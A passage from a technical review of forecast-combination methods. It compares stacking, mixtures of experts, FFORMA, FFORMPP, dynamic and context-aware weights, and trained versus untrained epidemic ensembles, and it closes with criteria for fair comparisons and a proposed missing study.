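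Bosch and colleagues compared 33 combination methods on 50 datasets with about 90,000 series. Their 11 forecasters included statistical models, neural networks, boosted trees and Chronos-Bolt, a foundation model (a large model pretrained on series from many fields). The table gives the average error relative to the median of the 11 forecasts, so a value below 1 means a smaller error than the median's. Each row shows the method with the best average rank in its category.

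| Method | Probability forecasts | Point forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best forecaster on held-out data | 1.001 | 1.026 |
| Weights from held-out errors | 0.963 | 0.989 |
| Greedy ensemble | 0.952 | 0.975 |
| Linear stacker | 0.947 | 0.975 |
| Nonlinear stacker | 1.011 | 1.033 |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.945 | 0.954 |

The greedy ensemble starts empty and repeatedly adds the forecaster that most reduces the error of the average, with repeats allowed. If it picks A three times and B and C once each, their weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. *Forecasting Time Series*, the documentation of the widely used open-source library AutoGluon, lists this method as the default.

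Linear stacking was 1% to 2% better than weights from held-out errors. Part of that gap may come from picking the best method in each category by its test results, since there were 18 linear stackers and only three methods that used held-out errors. Bosch and colleagues present their results as evidence against the forecast combination puzzle, but the puzzle arose with short records, and these datasets contain 110 million observations. Even with that much data, the nonlinear stackers did worse than the median.

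Multi-layer stacking combines several stackers. Bosch and colleagues fit 14 stackers on the first four held-out stretches, fit a greedy ensemble of them on the fifth, and then refit the stackers on all five. This gave the best probability forecasts on 20 of the 50 datasets and the best point forecasts on 17. It tended to do worse on the 11 datasets where the stackers differed most in accuracy, perhaps because one stretch is too little data to choose between them. The extra training for probability forecasts typically took 12 minutes, compared with 11 seconds for a linear stacker.

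They then removed the five strongest forecasters, including the best, Chronos-Bolt. Choosing a single forecaster then did 5.8% worse than the median of the remaining six, while multi-layer stacking still did 5.3% better than the median. Combining forecasters therefore matters most to users without a strong foundation model.

All of these methods except the nonlinear stackers keep their weights fixed until the user refits them. After equal periods of calm and turbulence, a linear stacker would give A and B half the weight each, and its error would be 1.25 in all conditions. ADE, whose weights change at every step, beat stacking on just over half of its test series.

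### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts makes the weights a function of current conditions $z$:

$$\hat y=\sum_i g_i(z)\,x_i,$$

where a gating network computes the weights $g_i(z)$, usually with a softmax so that they are positive and add up to one. Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton proposed the design in 1991. They trained the gating network and the forecasters, which they called experts, at the same time.

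They considered two obvious training objectives:

$$\Big(y-\sum_i g_i x_i\Big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i g_i\,(y-x_i)^2 .$$

The left expression is the loss of the combined forecast, and the right one is the weighted average of the experts' own losses. Jacobs and his co-authors objected to the left one because each expert learns to correct the error the others leave, so many experts contribute to every case. The right one encourages each expert to specialise in the cases where it has most of the weight. In the end they used a variant of the right one, $-\log\sum_i g_i\,e^{-(y-x_i)^2/2}$, with which the experts learned faster.

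Averaging the losses to encourage specialisation makes sense only while the forecasters are still learning. When the forecasts come from a survey or from models that are already trained, the gating network cannot change them, and the user cares only about the loss of the combined forecast.

### What FFORMA minimises

FFORMA (Feature-based Forecast Model Averaging) learns weights from a large collection of series (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, *FFORMA*, 2020). It combines nine standard forecasting methods, including ARIMA, exponential smoothing and three very simple ones, such as repeating the last value. It came second in the M4 competition, which used 100,000 series.

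According to the documentation of the *FFORMA* software package, training begins by removing one forecast horizon of observations from the end of each series. The nine methods forecast the removed observations, and the program records their errors. It also computes 42 features of the shortened series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality. Boosted trees then learn to map the features to nine scores, which a softmax converts into weights. For a new series, the user computes the features and uses the resulting weights to average the nine forecasts.

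The abstract of the 2020 paper states the goal as minimising the average loss "obtained from a weighted forecast combination", which could describe either objective. The formula is clear. As Li, Li and Kang (2023), in *Forecasting large collections of time series*, give it, FFORMA solves

$$\min_w\;\sum_{n}\sum_{i} w_i(F_n)\,L_{n,i},$$

where $F_n$ contains the features of series $n$ and $L_{n,i}$ is the loss of method $i$ on that series. This is the weighted average of the methods' own losses. *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) describes the objective in the same way, and *M4 methodology*, a description of the competition entry, adds that the loss was tailored to the competition's error measure.

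For squared errors, the two objectives differ by the same disagreement term as in the case of two forecasters. Li and colleagues give the version for any number of them:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{comb}}=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{MSE}_i-\sum_{i<j}w_iw_j\,D_{ij},$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the average squared difference between forecasts $i$ and $j$. FFORMA's objective has the form of the first sum and omits the second, so it does not reward diversity.

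In the earlier example, the forecasts are 18 and 23 degrees and the temperature is 20. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give a combined forecast of exactly 20, but the weighted average of the two squared errors is $0.6\times4+0.4\times9=6$. Giving the first forecaster all the weight lowers that average to 4, so training on the average loss would replace a perfect combined forecast with one that is two degrees off.

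FFORMA's objective is linear in the weights, so for any given features its minimum puts all the weight on the method with the lowest expected loss. If training fully minimized the expected loss, FFORMA would select one method for each series. In practice it averages methods because boosting starts from equal scores and changes them in small steps, so the weights are still spread out when training stops.

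This also limits the harm. With two forecasters and squared errors, the disagreement term $w(1-w)D$ is flat at equal weights, so both objectives initially change at the same rate as the weights move away from one half. They conflict only once the weights become uneven.

FFORMA is thus closer to performance forecasting than it first appears, because its training uses only a table of features and a table of losses, not the forecasts or outcomes themselves.

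### Does rewarding diversity help?

Felici and Sudoso (2023), in *Optimizing accuracy and diversity*, trained a neural network to produce weights from the raw series. The loss was the absolute error of the combined forecast divided by the absolute error of an equally weighted combination. They repeat Ma and Fildes's criticism that FFORMA's objective can lead to poor combinations, although elsewhere in the paper they describe FFORMA as minimising the combined error.

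For each training series, the full method solves a small optimisation problem that favours forecasting methods with low errors and penalises pairs whose errors are correlated. A second branch, added to the network, learns to predict which forecasting methods the solution includes, and its output scales the scores that determine the ensemble weights.

The table compares these methods on M4 and on California road traffic. It uses the M4 competition's measure, which averages two kinds of error relative to a naive forecast, so a score of 1 is no better than the naive forecast.

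| Method | M4 yearly | M4 quarterly | M4 monthly | Traffic, daily | Traffic, hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.949 | 0.916 | 0.911 | 1.267 | 0.975 |
| Fixed weights fitted to each series | 0.946 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 1.017 | 0.507 |
| FFORMA | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.804 | 0.483 |
| Network trained on the combined error | 0.801 | 0.845 | 0.862 | 0.792 | 0.422 |
| Full method with the diversity branch | 0.794 | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 0.411 |

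On M4, training on the combined error made almost no difference, and the network did slightly worse than FFORMA on two of the three groups. On hourly traffic it was 13% better. But the network also uses the raw series instead of 42 fixed features, so the gain may come from its inputs rather than its objective.

The full method was 0.6% to 1.7% better than FFORMA on M4, and Felici and Sudoso found the differences statistically significant. These small gaps deserve caution because the published figures are inconsistent. For yearly series, the two errors that make up the measure fell by 17% and 2%, so the combined measure should have fallen by 2% to 17%, not by 0.6%.

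The gains over equal weights are much larger, from 6% to 16% on M4. They are partly due to the pool of methods, since equal weights give a third of the total weight to the three simplest. Felici and Sudoso cite Lichtendahl and Winkler's finding that a trimmed average of some of the methods was nearly as accurate as FFORMA on M4.

### Predicting errors instead, on the same series

Thiyanga Talagala, a co-author of FFORMA, built *FFORMPP* with Feng Li and Yanfei Kang. It uses features similar to FFORMA's but predicts each method's error, measured as the mean absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast on the training data. For each series, FFORMPP picks the four methods with the lowest predicted errors and takes the median of their forecasts. It chooses from seven methods for yearly series and ten for all others.

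An earlier method from the same group used a random forest classifier to pick the best forecasting method, which discards information about near ties. If three methods have errors of 1.31, 1.30 and 3.4, the classifier is trained to treat the second as right and the other two as equally wrong. Predicting the errors instead shows that the first two are nearly equal.

| Method | All M4 series | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
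|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMPP, lowest predicted error only | 1.75 | 3.37 | 1.17 | 1.05 | 2.53 | 4.26 | 1.06 |
| FFORMPP, median of the best four | 1.57 | 3.07 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 2.46 | 3.62 | 0.96 |
| FFORMA | 1.54 | 3.06 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 2.11 | 3.34 | 0.81 |
| Median of all methods | 1.66 | 3.29 | 1.22 | 0.95 | 2.57 | 3.52 | 1.33 |
| Competition winner | 1.53 | 2.98 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 2.36 | 3.45 | 0.89 |

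Predicting errors and learning weights performed within 2% of each other on yearly, quarterly and monthly series, which make up 95% of the total. FFORMA was better on the rest, by 8% on daily series and 14% to 16% on weekly and hourly ones.

The training data may explain that gap. FFORMA learned from earlier parts of the M4 series, while FFORMPP learned from two older competitions and 10,000 simulated series for each frequency. For weekly, daily and hourly data, FFORMPP had only simulated series. The two methods also differ in their pools, features and learning algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of predicting errors.

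In another test, the error model depended heavily on its training set. Trained on about 2,000 real monthly series alone, FFORMPP had an error of 1.47 on the monthly M4 series. Adding the simulated series reduced it to 0.89. Simpler linear regressions, one per method, needed less data but had an error of 1.05.

FFORMPP can also save computing time, because the user runs only the chosen methods, while FFORMA needs all nine forecasts. The saving is limited on monthly series, because ARIMA takes about two thirds of the total time for all the methods and FFORMPP chooses it for 89% of those series.

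### Weights for each time step

FFORMA learns by comparing many series, and it gives each series one set of weights for the whole forecast horizon. It can learn, for example, which methods suit a series with a strong trend. A user with a single long series instead needs to know which forecaster suits the present moment, so the training examples are time steps, as in ADE.

Fazla, Aydin and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Ensemble Learning for Time Series*, learn weights for each step. Their model receives every feature that any forecaster uses, along with others such as the day of the week, and they train it to minimise

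$$\sum_t \ell\Big(y_t,\;\sum_i w_i(z_t)\,x_{i,t}\Big),$$

the loss of the combined forecast. If one wind-power forecaster uses output over the past 7 hours, wind speed and wind direction, and another uses output over the past 24 hours and wind direction, the weight model sees all four features.

Fazla and colleagues do not give the forecasts to the model that learns the weights, because forecasts are often so highly correlated that a model has difficulty learning from them, and because they tend to crowd out the other features. Stacking, by contrast, uses the forecasts as its inputs.

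They train the forecasters on the first part of the data and the weight model on the second, so that the weight model learns from out-of-sample errors. They also compare boosted trees with a neural network, and three kinds of weights: unconstrained weights, weights that sum to one, and nonnegative weights that sum to one. None of these was best on every dataset. They report significant improvements over conventional combinations on data from well-known competitions.

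TimeFuse, which Zhining Liu and colleagues published in 2025, applies the idea to each stretch of input data given to a pool of neural forecasters. It summarises the stretch with statistical features, and a small model turns them into weights. Training on stretches from several datasets at once lets the weight model handle datasets it has not seen. This combines FFORMA's learning across series with weights that change from one forecast to the next.

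Weights can also respond to the forecasts themselves without any training on past outcomes. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* chooses new weights each time by solving, in its simplest form,

$$\min_w\;\sum_i w_i^2\,(x_i-\bar x)^2+\lambda\sum_i (w_i-s_i)^2,$$

with non-negative weights that add up to one. Here $\bar x$ is the centre of the current forecasts, and the $s_i$ are prior weights, for example from past errors. The first term reduces the weight of forecasts far from the centre, and the second keeps the weights near the prior ones.

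Suppose the forecasts are 19, 20 and 24, the centre is their average of 21, and $\lambda=5$. With equal prior weights, the solution weights are 0.32, 0.48 and 0.20. If the third forecaster has the best record and the prior weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the solution weights are 0.27, 0.41 and 0.32. The third forecaster's good record partly offsets the weight lost because today's forecast is far from the centre.

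The method outperformed the benchmarks both on Walmart sales, where every forecaster had a full record, and on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, where forecasters join and leave. The paper also proves that, as the number of forecasters grows, the method's error approaches its minimum at the same rate as the error of equal weights. The proof assumes that the forecasts are independent draws from a common distribution, so no forecaster is systematically better informed. The first term doesn't help when A and B are the only forecasters, because two forecasts are always equally far from their average.

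### Input-dependent weights for probability forecasts

For probability forecasts, the two objectives are the log score of the combined density, $\log\sum_i w_i p_i(y)$, and the weighted average of the individual log scores, $\sum_i w_i\log p_i(y)$. The combined score is never lower than the average.

Suppose one forecaster gives the outcome a density of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.1 on half of all days, and the densities are swapped on the rest. Each forecaster has an average log score of −1.61. Equal weights give a density of 0.25 every day and a log score of −1.39. The weighted average of the individual scores is −1.61 whatever the weights, so it does not reflect the gain from combining the forecasts.

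Stacking probability forecasts means choosing the weights that maximise the combined forecast's score on out-of-sample data. Bayesian hierarchical stacking, developed by Yao, Pirš, Vehtari and Gelman, also lets the weights depend on conditions $z$. Each forecaster $i$ gets a value, for example $\alpha_i(z)=\mu_i+\beta_i z$, and a softmax turns these values into weights. The slopes $\beta_i$ determine how much the weights change with $z$.

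Estimating many such slopes from limited data would again produce scattered weights. The Bayesian model therefore gives the slopes a prior centred on zero and estimates from the data how widely they vary. When the data give little evidence that the best weights depend on $z$, the slopes shrink toward zero and the method approaches ordinary stacking. If $z$ is a categorical variable such as region, categories with few observations get weights close to those of the others.

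Oelrich and colleagues' caliper method, which scores each forecaster separately, did better than weights optimised on similar past cases for two of their four targets and worse for the other two.

### The trade-off

The argument for learning weights directly is that the best weights depend on how forecasters' errors are correlated, which separate predictions of each forecaster's loss don't capture. Suppose forecasters 1 and 2 always make the same error, forecaster 3's error is uncorrelated with theirs, and all three have an error variance of 1. The best weights give half to forecaster 3 and half to the other two together, for a mean squared error of 0.5. Even if three separate error models predicted these losses perfectly, inverse-loss weighting would give each forecaster one third, for a mean squared error of 0.56.

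Learned weights are right only for the pool the user trained them on. If forecaster 2 leaves, inverse-loss weights become one half each, which is optimal, but learned weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, rescaled to add up to one, become 0.33 and 0.67, and the error rises to 0.56.

The effect of removing a forecaster depends on the pool. *FRANS* (2022) cites a finding that removing one of FFORMA's methods reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. Adding a forecaster is harder, because a model with one output per forecaster has no output for the new one. If each forecaster has its own error model instead, a new one can be added without changing the others.

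Defenders of learned weights can reply that retraining is often quick. Felici and Sudoso trained their network in two to six minutes on a laptop, and most of the computing time went into running the forecasting methods on old data to get out-of-sample forecasts. A separate error model needs the same data for a new forecaster. A weight model can also handle a pool of any size by applying one shared scoring function to each forecaster's own features and passing the scores through a softmax. But when the forecasters are people or private models, neither approach can be used until a record has built up.

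Someone using an error model can also address correlation between forecasters, either by dropping near-duplicates beforehand, as ADE's correlation penalty tries to do, or by using the conditionally optimal weights, which need one covariance matrix from past data in addition to the predicted errors. Any method that uses correlations has to estimate them, and a weight model that lets them vary with conditions has to estimate more from the same data. In Bosch and colleagues' tests, nonlinear stackers benefited most from extra held-out data but were still less accurate than a plain median.

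Predicted losses are also easier to check than directly learned weights. After each outcome, the user can compare every predicted loss with the actual one and see which error model has failed. Nobody observes the best weight for a single step, so the user can judge a weight model only by its combined loss over many steps. *FFORMPP* charts how each feature affects each method's predicted error, showing, for example, that strong autocorrelation lowers the predicted error of ARIMA. Felici and Sudoso plot which parts of a series led their network to select a method, but these plots do not show how much weight the method received.

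The combined forecast's loss is what matters, however, and accurate predictions of the individual losses can still produce bad weights if the conversion rule is wrong. One compromise is to predict the losses separately and learn only the conversion. Li and colleagues describe an earlier method that predicted the errors of nine forecasting methods from 26 features and turned them into weights with a tailored softmax. If the user sets the constant $\gamma$ in such a softmax by minimising the combined forecast's loss on held-out data, the conversion has only one number to learn, whatever the size of the pool. Forecasters can then be added or removed without retraining the loss predictors for the rest, although two identical forecasters would still get twice the weight they should.

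## Comparisons of the methods on the same data

The value of an error model depends on how it compares with equal weights, past-error weights and learned weights when all combine the same forecasts. ADE did well in one such test on 62 series, but the test covered only forecasts one step ahead. Many users need longer forecasts, whose outcomes arrive later.

### Forecasts up to 18 steps ahead

Cerqueira and Torgo (2023), in *Multi-output Ensembles for Multi-step Forecasting*, ran ADE and its rivals on 3,568 series, including electricity use, cash withdrawals, solar power, road traffic and New York taxi rides. They trained 40 models, all versions of ten learning algorithms. Each model predicted the next 18 values at once from the last five. They discarded the quarter of the models with the largest validation errors and combined the remaining 30 in nine ways:

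- equal weights
- weights based on errors over the last 50 steps
- the single forecaster with the smallest error over the last 50 steps
- ADE
- EWA, MLpol and fixed share, a variant of EWA that keeps some weight on every forecaster so that a poor one can recover quickly
- fixed weights based on training errors
- the single forecaster with the smallest training error

They describe stacking in their review of methods but did not test it, so the comparison includes no learned weights.

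Only ADE and recent-error weights had a lower error than equal weights on the median series. If differences under 1% count as draws, ADE beat equal weights on about 40% of the series, drew on 35% and lost on 25%. Equal weights had the third-best average rank, and rules that followed a single forecaster ranked near the bottom.

Equal weights were a fairly strong baseline here, because Cerqueira and Torgo had already removed the worst quarter of the models. The choice of weights also mattered little because many of the models were near copies, which make similar errors. Ten of the 40 were nearest-neighbour regressions that differed only in their settings, and another 14 were ensembles of decision trees.

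The advantage of dynamic weights shrank as the horizon grew. One step ahead, five of the eight other rules beat equal weights at the median, but only two did at 18 steps. ADE was best one step ahead, while recent-error weights rose from fourth to first by step 18. In a later version of the paper, Cerqueira and Torgo suggest ADE or recent-error weights for short horizons and consider equal weights competitive for long ones.

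### Why late outcomes hurt dynamic weights

Nobody can measure the error of an 18-step forecast until 18 steps after its release. Suppose a 20-step window again sets the weights for A and B, and their mean squared errors are the same at 18 steps as at one step. With one-step forecasts, a turbulent spell had to last about 29 steps before the window's cumulative error fell to that of equal weights. With 18-step forecasts, the spell must last about 97 steps, because the user sets the weights for the first 18 turbulent steps before seeing any turbulent loss.

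An error model can use current conditions instead, but these may change before the outcome. If calm and turbulent spells last 20 steps on average, conditions have a 5% chance of changing at each step. The chance that conditions at the target step match today's is then 95% one step ahead and 57.5% at 18 steps. Compared with equal weights, the best weights for those probabilities reduce the combined forecast's error by 29% at one step and by less than 1% at 18 steps. Conditions known in advance, such as the hour of the day or a public holiday, remain useful at long horizons.

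Long-horizon errors are also a noisier measure of skill. Consecutive 18-step forecasts cover mostly the same future steps, so one unexpected change can cause errors in many of them. A 50-step window holds fewer than three forecasts that do not overlap.

Cerqueira and Torgo tried four ways of setting weights across the horizon: from average errors over all 18 steps, separately for each step, from one-step errors only, and from 18-step errors only. The choice made no significant difference, but ADE and recent-error weights did best with one-step errors. One-step errors are the most recent and overlap the least, although a forecaster that is good one step ahead may not be good 18 steps ahead.

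Cerqueira and Torgo do not say that they withheld the longer-horizon errors until a real user would have known them. If the rules used those errors early, dynamic weights would do even worse at long horizons in practice than in this test.

### Older comparisons on thousands of series

*A study on Ensemble Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Gastinger, Nicolas and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 methods of combining the same nine forecasters, in 54 configurations. It tested them on 16,471 series from the M3, M4 and M5 forecasting competitions and the US Federal Reserve's economic database. The methods ranged from equal weights and formulas based on validation errors to stacking and FFORMA, but included no error model.

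The group with the best average ranks contained only weighted averages whose weights were equal or came from a formula. An equal-weight average of four statistical methods (exponential smoothing, ARIMA, Theta and TBATS, which handles complex seasonal patterns) ranked first. But it was in the bottom quarter by number of series won, and the three methods with the most wins were single forecasters. A simple average rarely does badly on a series, so it can have the best average rank while winning few series.

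FFORMA's average rank was close to the best on M3 (about 24) and M4 (about 23), but it was 35 on M5, which contains daily sales of Walmart products. Gastinger and colleagues suspect that it did badly there because it was trained on M4 series and its features don't include outside variables such as prices and promotions. The best methods on M5 used those variables to correct a single forecast. One of them started from a naive forecast, so on these data outside information mattered more than the choice of forecasters.

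Gastinger and colleagues then tried to predict which combination method would suit each series. For each configuration, they trained a classifier on FFORMA's 42 features and seven others to predict whether that configuration would be among the best few. Predicting a shortlist was much easier than predicting the winner. When the classifiers chose about 11 configurations, the best of them had an average rank of 7.5 on 1,632 new series, which was better than choosing at random or choosing the configurations that had ranked best overall. When the classifiers chose fewer than two, the average rank was above 25, about as poor as always using the four-method average.

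Vaiciukynas and colleagues also tested their rank-predicting method with equal weights for the selected forecasters instead of weights based on rank. The average percentage error rose only from 9.21% to 9.25%, still far below Theta's 11.05%, so nearly all of the improvement over Theta came from choosing forecasters and averaging them.

On monthly series, their improvement over Theta fell from 25% at six months to 10% at five years. On daily series, it rose from 7% at 15 days to 18% at one year, then fell to 10% at two years. The method relies on general features of a series, which go out of date more slowly than recent errors. However, the results at different horizons are not directly comparable, because only the longer series had enough data to test the longer horizons.

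### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent comparison, by Bosch and colleagues, shows that how much a weighting method helps depends on the pool of forecasters as well as on the method. When they removed the five strongest forecasters, the gain over the median for probability forecasts fell from 3.7% to 0.6% for weights based on held-out errors, and from 5.3% to 2.2% for the best linear stacker.

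Choosing a single forecaster worked best when the choice was based only on the latest held-out stretch, which suggests older errors were a worse guide. The paper did not test an error model, but it suggests feature-based weights like FFORMA's as an extension.

Other recent work compares learned weights mainly with simple averages. *Breaking Silos* (2025), which introduced TimeFuse, reports that TimeFuse had lower errors than the mean or median of the best few forecasters on every long-term forecasting task. The best number of forecasters to average was ten on one dataset of electricity transformer readings and two on road traffic. Comparing a new method with an average of a fixed number of forecasters could therefore make it look better than it is.

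*REATS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to set the weights. The model was trained on text descriptions of each series, covering features such as trend, seasonality and noise. It also receives the weights that would have worked best on similar past stretches. The paper reports better results than competing ensembles on eight benchmarks. Its overview of rival approaches includes fixed weights and neural networks that output weights, but no models that predict forecasters' errors.

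Equal weights are hard to beat when the forecasters are about equally good. *The Simulacrum* (2026) presents a neural method that learns to combine ARIMA and exponential smoothing. On a public archive of time series, the method was more accurate than either model alone on almost all datasets. But it beat an equal-weight average of the two in only 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

*Synapse* (2025) describes weighting six foundation models at each step according to their expected performance. In its tests, an oracle that picks the best model with hindsight beats each individual model by a large margin, though part of that margin is luck that no method can predict.

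### COVID-19 and influenza forecasts

Epidemic forecasting is a stricter test because teams submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined weekly forecasts from many teams, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the combined forecast in its official communications. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiments behind the Hub's choice of weights.

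Each forecast was a set of quantiles for reported cases or deaths one to four weeks ahead. The loss was the weighted interval score, which averages the errors of all the quantiles. The main trained ensemble kept the ten forecasters with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks, measured relative to a naive baseline, and weighted them with a softmax of those scores. Every week, Ray and colleagues chose the softmax constant that would have given the best combined forecast over those 12 weeks, and they could choose zero, which gives equal weights. They compared this ensemble with the median of all the forecasts, which requires no training.

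The researchers developed the methods on data up to April 2021, fixed their choices, and then tested the methods on new forecasts until March 2022. During development, training improved the forecasts of both cases and deaths. In the later test, it still improved the forecasts of deaths but made those of cases worse. In a parallel test on European countries, the trained methods did worse than the plain median for both.

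Ray and colleagues attribute the difference to how the forecasters behaved. Deaths follow cases by some weeks, so good forecasters of deaths could anticipate turning points, and some were consistently good. Cases have no such early signal, and the forecasters with the best recent records were often those that extended the current trend.

In July 2021, only one model predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It then predicted continued growth as the wave faded and had the worst score a few weeks later. The trained ensemble raised this model's weight as its accuracy fell sharply. The same thing happened with another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022. Weights chosen with hindsight would have favoured each model early in the wave and dropped it near the peak. These hindsight weights were only weakly correlated from one week to the next.

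In a retrospective test, capping each forecaster's weight at 20% or 30% greatly improved the forecasts of cases, mostly near the peaks. A 10% cap, which gives all ten forecasters equal weight, did not help. The Hub adopted a 30% cap in January 2022.

Missing forecasts made matters worse in Europe. About half of the models covered only a few countries, so the trained ensemble of the ten best models had only a few forecasts for many countries. Ray and colleagues suggest including all the forecasters or weighting them separately in groups of countries.

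Ray and colleagues consider weights that depend on conditions, such as recent trends in cases, the most promising way forward, but they did not test this idea. An error model could learn that a forecaster does well when cases rise and badly near a peak. It would need a record covering several waves, which few forecasters had, and it would have to detect when a peak is approaching.

In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) applied the same weighting formula, with the 30% cap, to forecasts of US influenza hospital admissions. They used training windows of two, four and six weeks, and combined the forecasts by weighted median and weighted mean. The table gives the weighted interval score divided by the untrained median's score, so values below 1 mean that training helped.

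| Trained ensemble | National 2022–23 | National 2023–24 | National 2024–25 | States 2022–23 | States 2023–24 | States 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
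| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

Training helped in 23 of the 36 cases, but every trained version did worse than the untrained median at least once. Six weeks was the best training window for the national median in 2023–24 and the worst a year later, when admissions changed quickly and had several peaks. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the untrained median may remain the better choice until one trained version performs consistently.

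They also point out that at least one trained ensemble beat the untrained median in every season, both nationally and across states. That is weak evidence for training, because if each of six versions had an even chance of beating the median and their results were independent, at least one would beat it 98% of the time.

### What a fair test needs

Testers should first compare a new weighting method with strong, simple baselines. Equal weights are the minimum, but a trimmed average, which leaves out extreme forecasts or forecasters with poor records, is often better. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* reports that Jose and Winkler found in 2008 that averages limiting the influence of extreme forecasts were more accurate than the plain mean. The comparison should also include weights based on past errors, with the window tuned on earlier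 data as carefully as the new method. The influenza results show how much a fixed window can help or hurt.

All methods should combine the same forecasts and have access to the same information. If only the error model uses a measure of market volatility, its gain may come from that measure rather than from predicting losses. Comparing it with a stacker that has the same features would separate the two effects. The comparison of FFORMPP with FFORMA lacked this control.

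Comparisons must also use only the information a user would have had at the time, which rules out training on revised data, as Ray and colleagues warn. For the same reason, a test should withhold long-horizon errors from the weighting rules until after the outcome.

A comparison needs forecasts from many starting points, over more than one test period, to show whether a method's lead holds when conditions change. Bosch and colleagues scored each series on its final window only, and the Ethereum test of predicted losses, regrets and z-scores covered less than two days. Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks also give different results each time they are trained, so a test should repeat the training with several random seeds and report the spread. Testers should fix the settings before the final test, as Ray and colleagues did, because choosing the best of many settings on the test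 data produces gains by chance. This problem also affects the largest gains reported for US industrial production.

A test of the average loss difference shows whether a gain is larger than the noise. If a method's mean squared error is 2% lower than that of equal weights, and the errors of the two combined forecasts are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.98, the average loss difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,600 independent steps. The test also has to allow for overlapping forecasts, which contain fewer independent steps than their number suggests, and for related series, which are not separate evidence.

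Ranks and win counts don't measure the size of the gains, so a comparison needs both. If a method's error is 0.1% lower than that of equal weights on 90 series and 20% higher on the other 10, it wins 90% of the comparisons, but its error is 1.9% higher on average. Average ranks also depend on which other methods are included. Adding several near copies of one method can change the order of the others, which makes ranks hard to compare across studies.

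### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to compare error models that predict loss, regret and rank with learned weights on many series. The closest studies each leave out part of it:

| Study | Series | Past-error weights | Target of the error model | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerqueira and colleagues | 62 | Yes | Absolute error | Stacking |
| Cerqueira and Torgo | 3,568 | Yes | Absolute error | None |
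| Oelrich and colleagues | 4 | No | Log score | Fixed and local optimised weights |
| *FFORMPP* | 100,000 | No | Scaled error | FFORMA |
| Vaiciukynas and colleagues | 12,561 | No | Rank | None |
| Pfeffer and colleagues | 1 live price | Yes | Loss, regret, z-score | None |
| Gastinger and colleagues | 16,471 | Yes | No error model | Stacking, FFORMA |
| Bosch and colleagues | About 90,000 | Yes | No error model | Stacking of several kinds |

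Only the studies in the first three rows and *FFORMPP* use more than one series to compare an error model with another method that goes beyond simple averages. None of them varies the target. Pfeffer and colleagues vary the target but do not test learned weights.

The missing test would take little work, because Cerqueira and Torgo have published their code and data, and every combination method can reuse one stored set of forecasts. A researcher could train the same kind of boosted trees on the same features to predict loss, regret, z-score and rank, and train a fifth version to produce weights that minimise the loss of the combined forecast. Converting the four predictions to weights with the same softmax, with a constant tuned on held-out data, would separate the effect of the target from the effect of the conversion rule. The researcher could then repeat the test with recent errors as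 the only features, to measure how much of any gain comes from knowing the current conditions.
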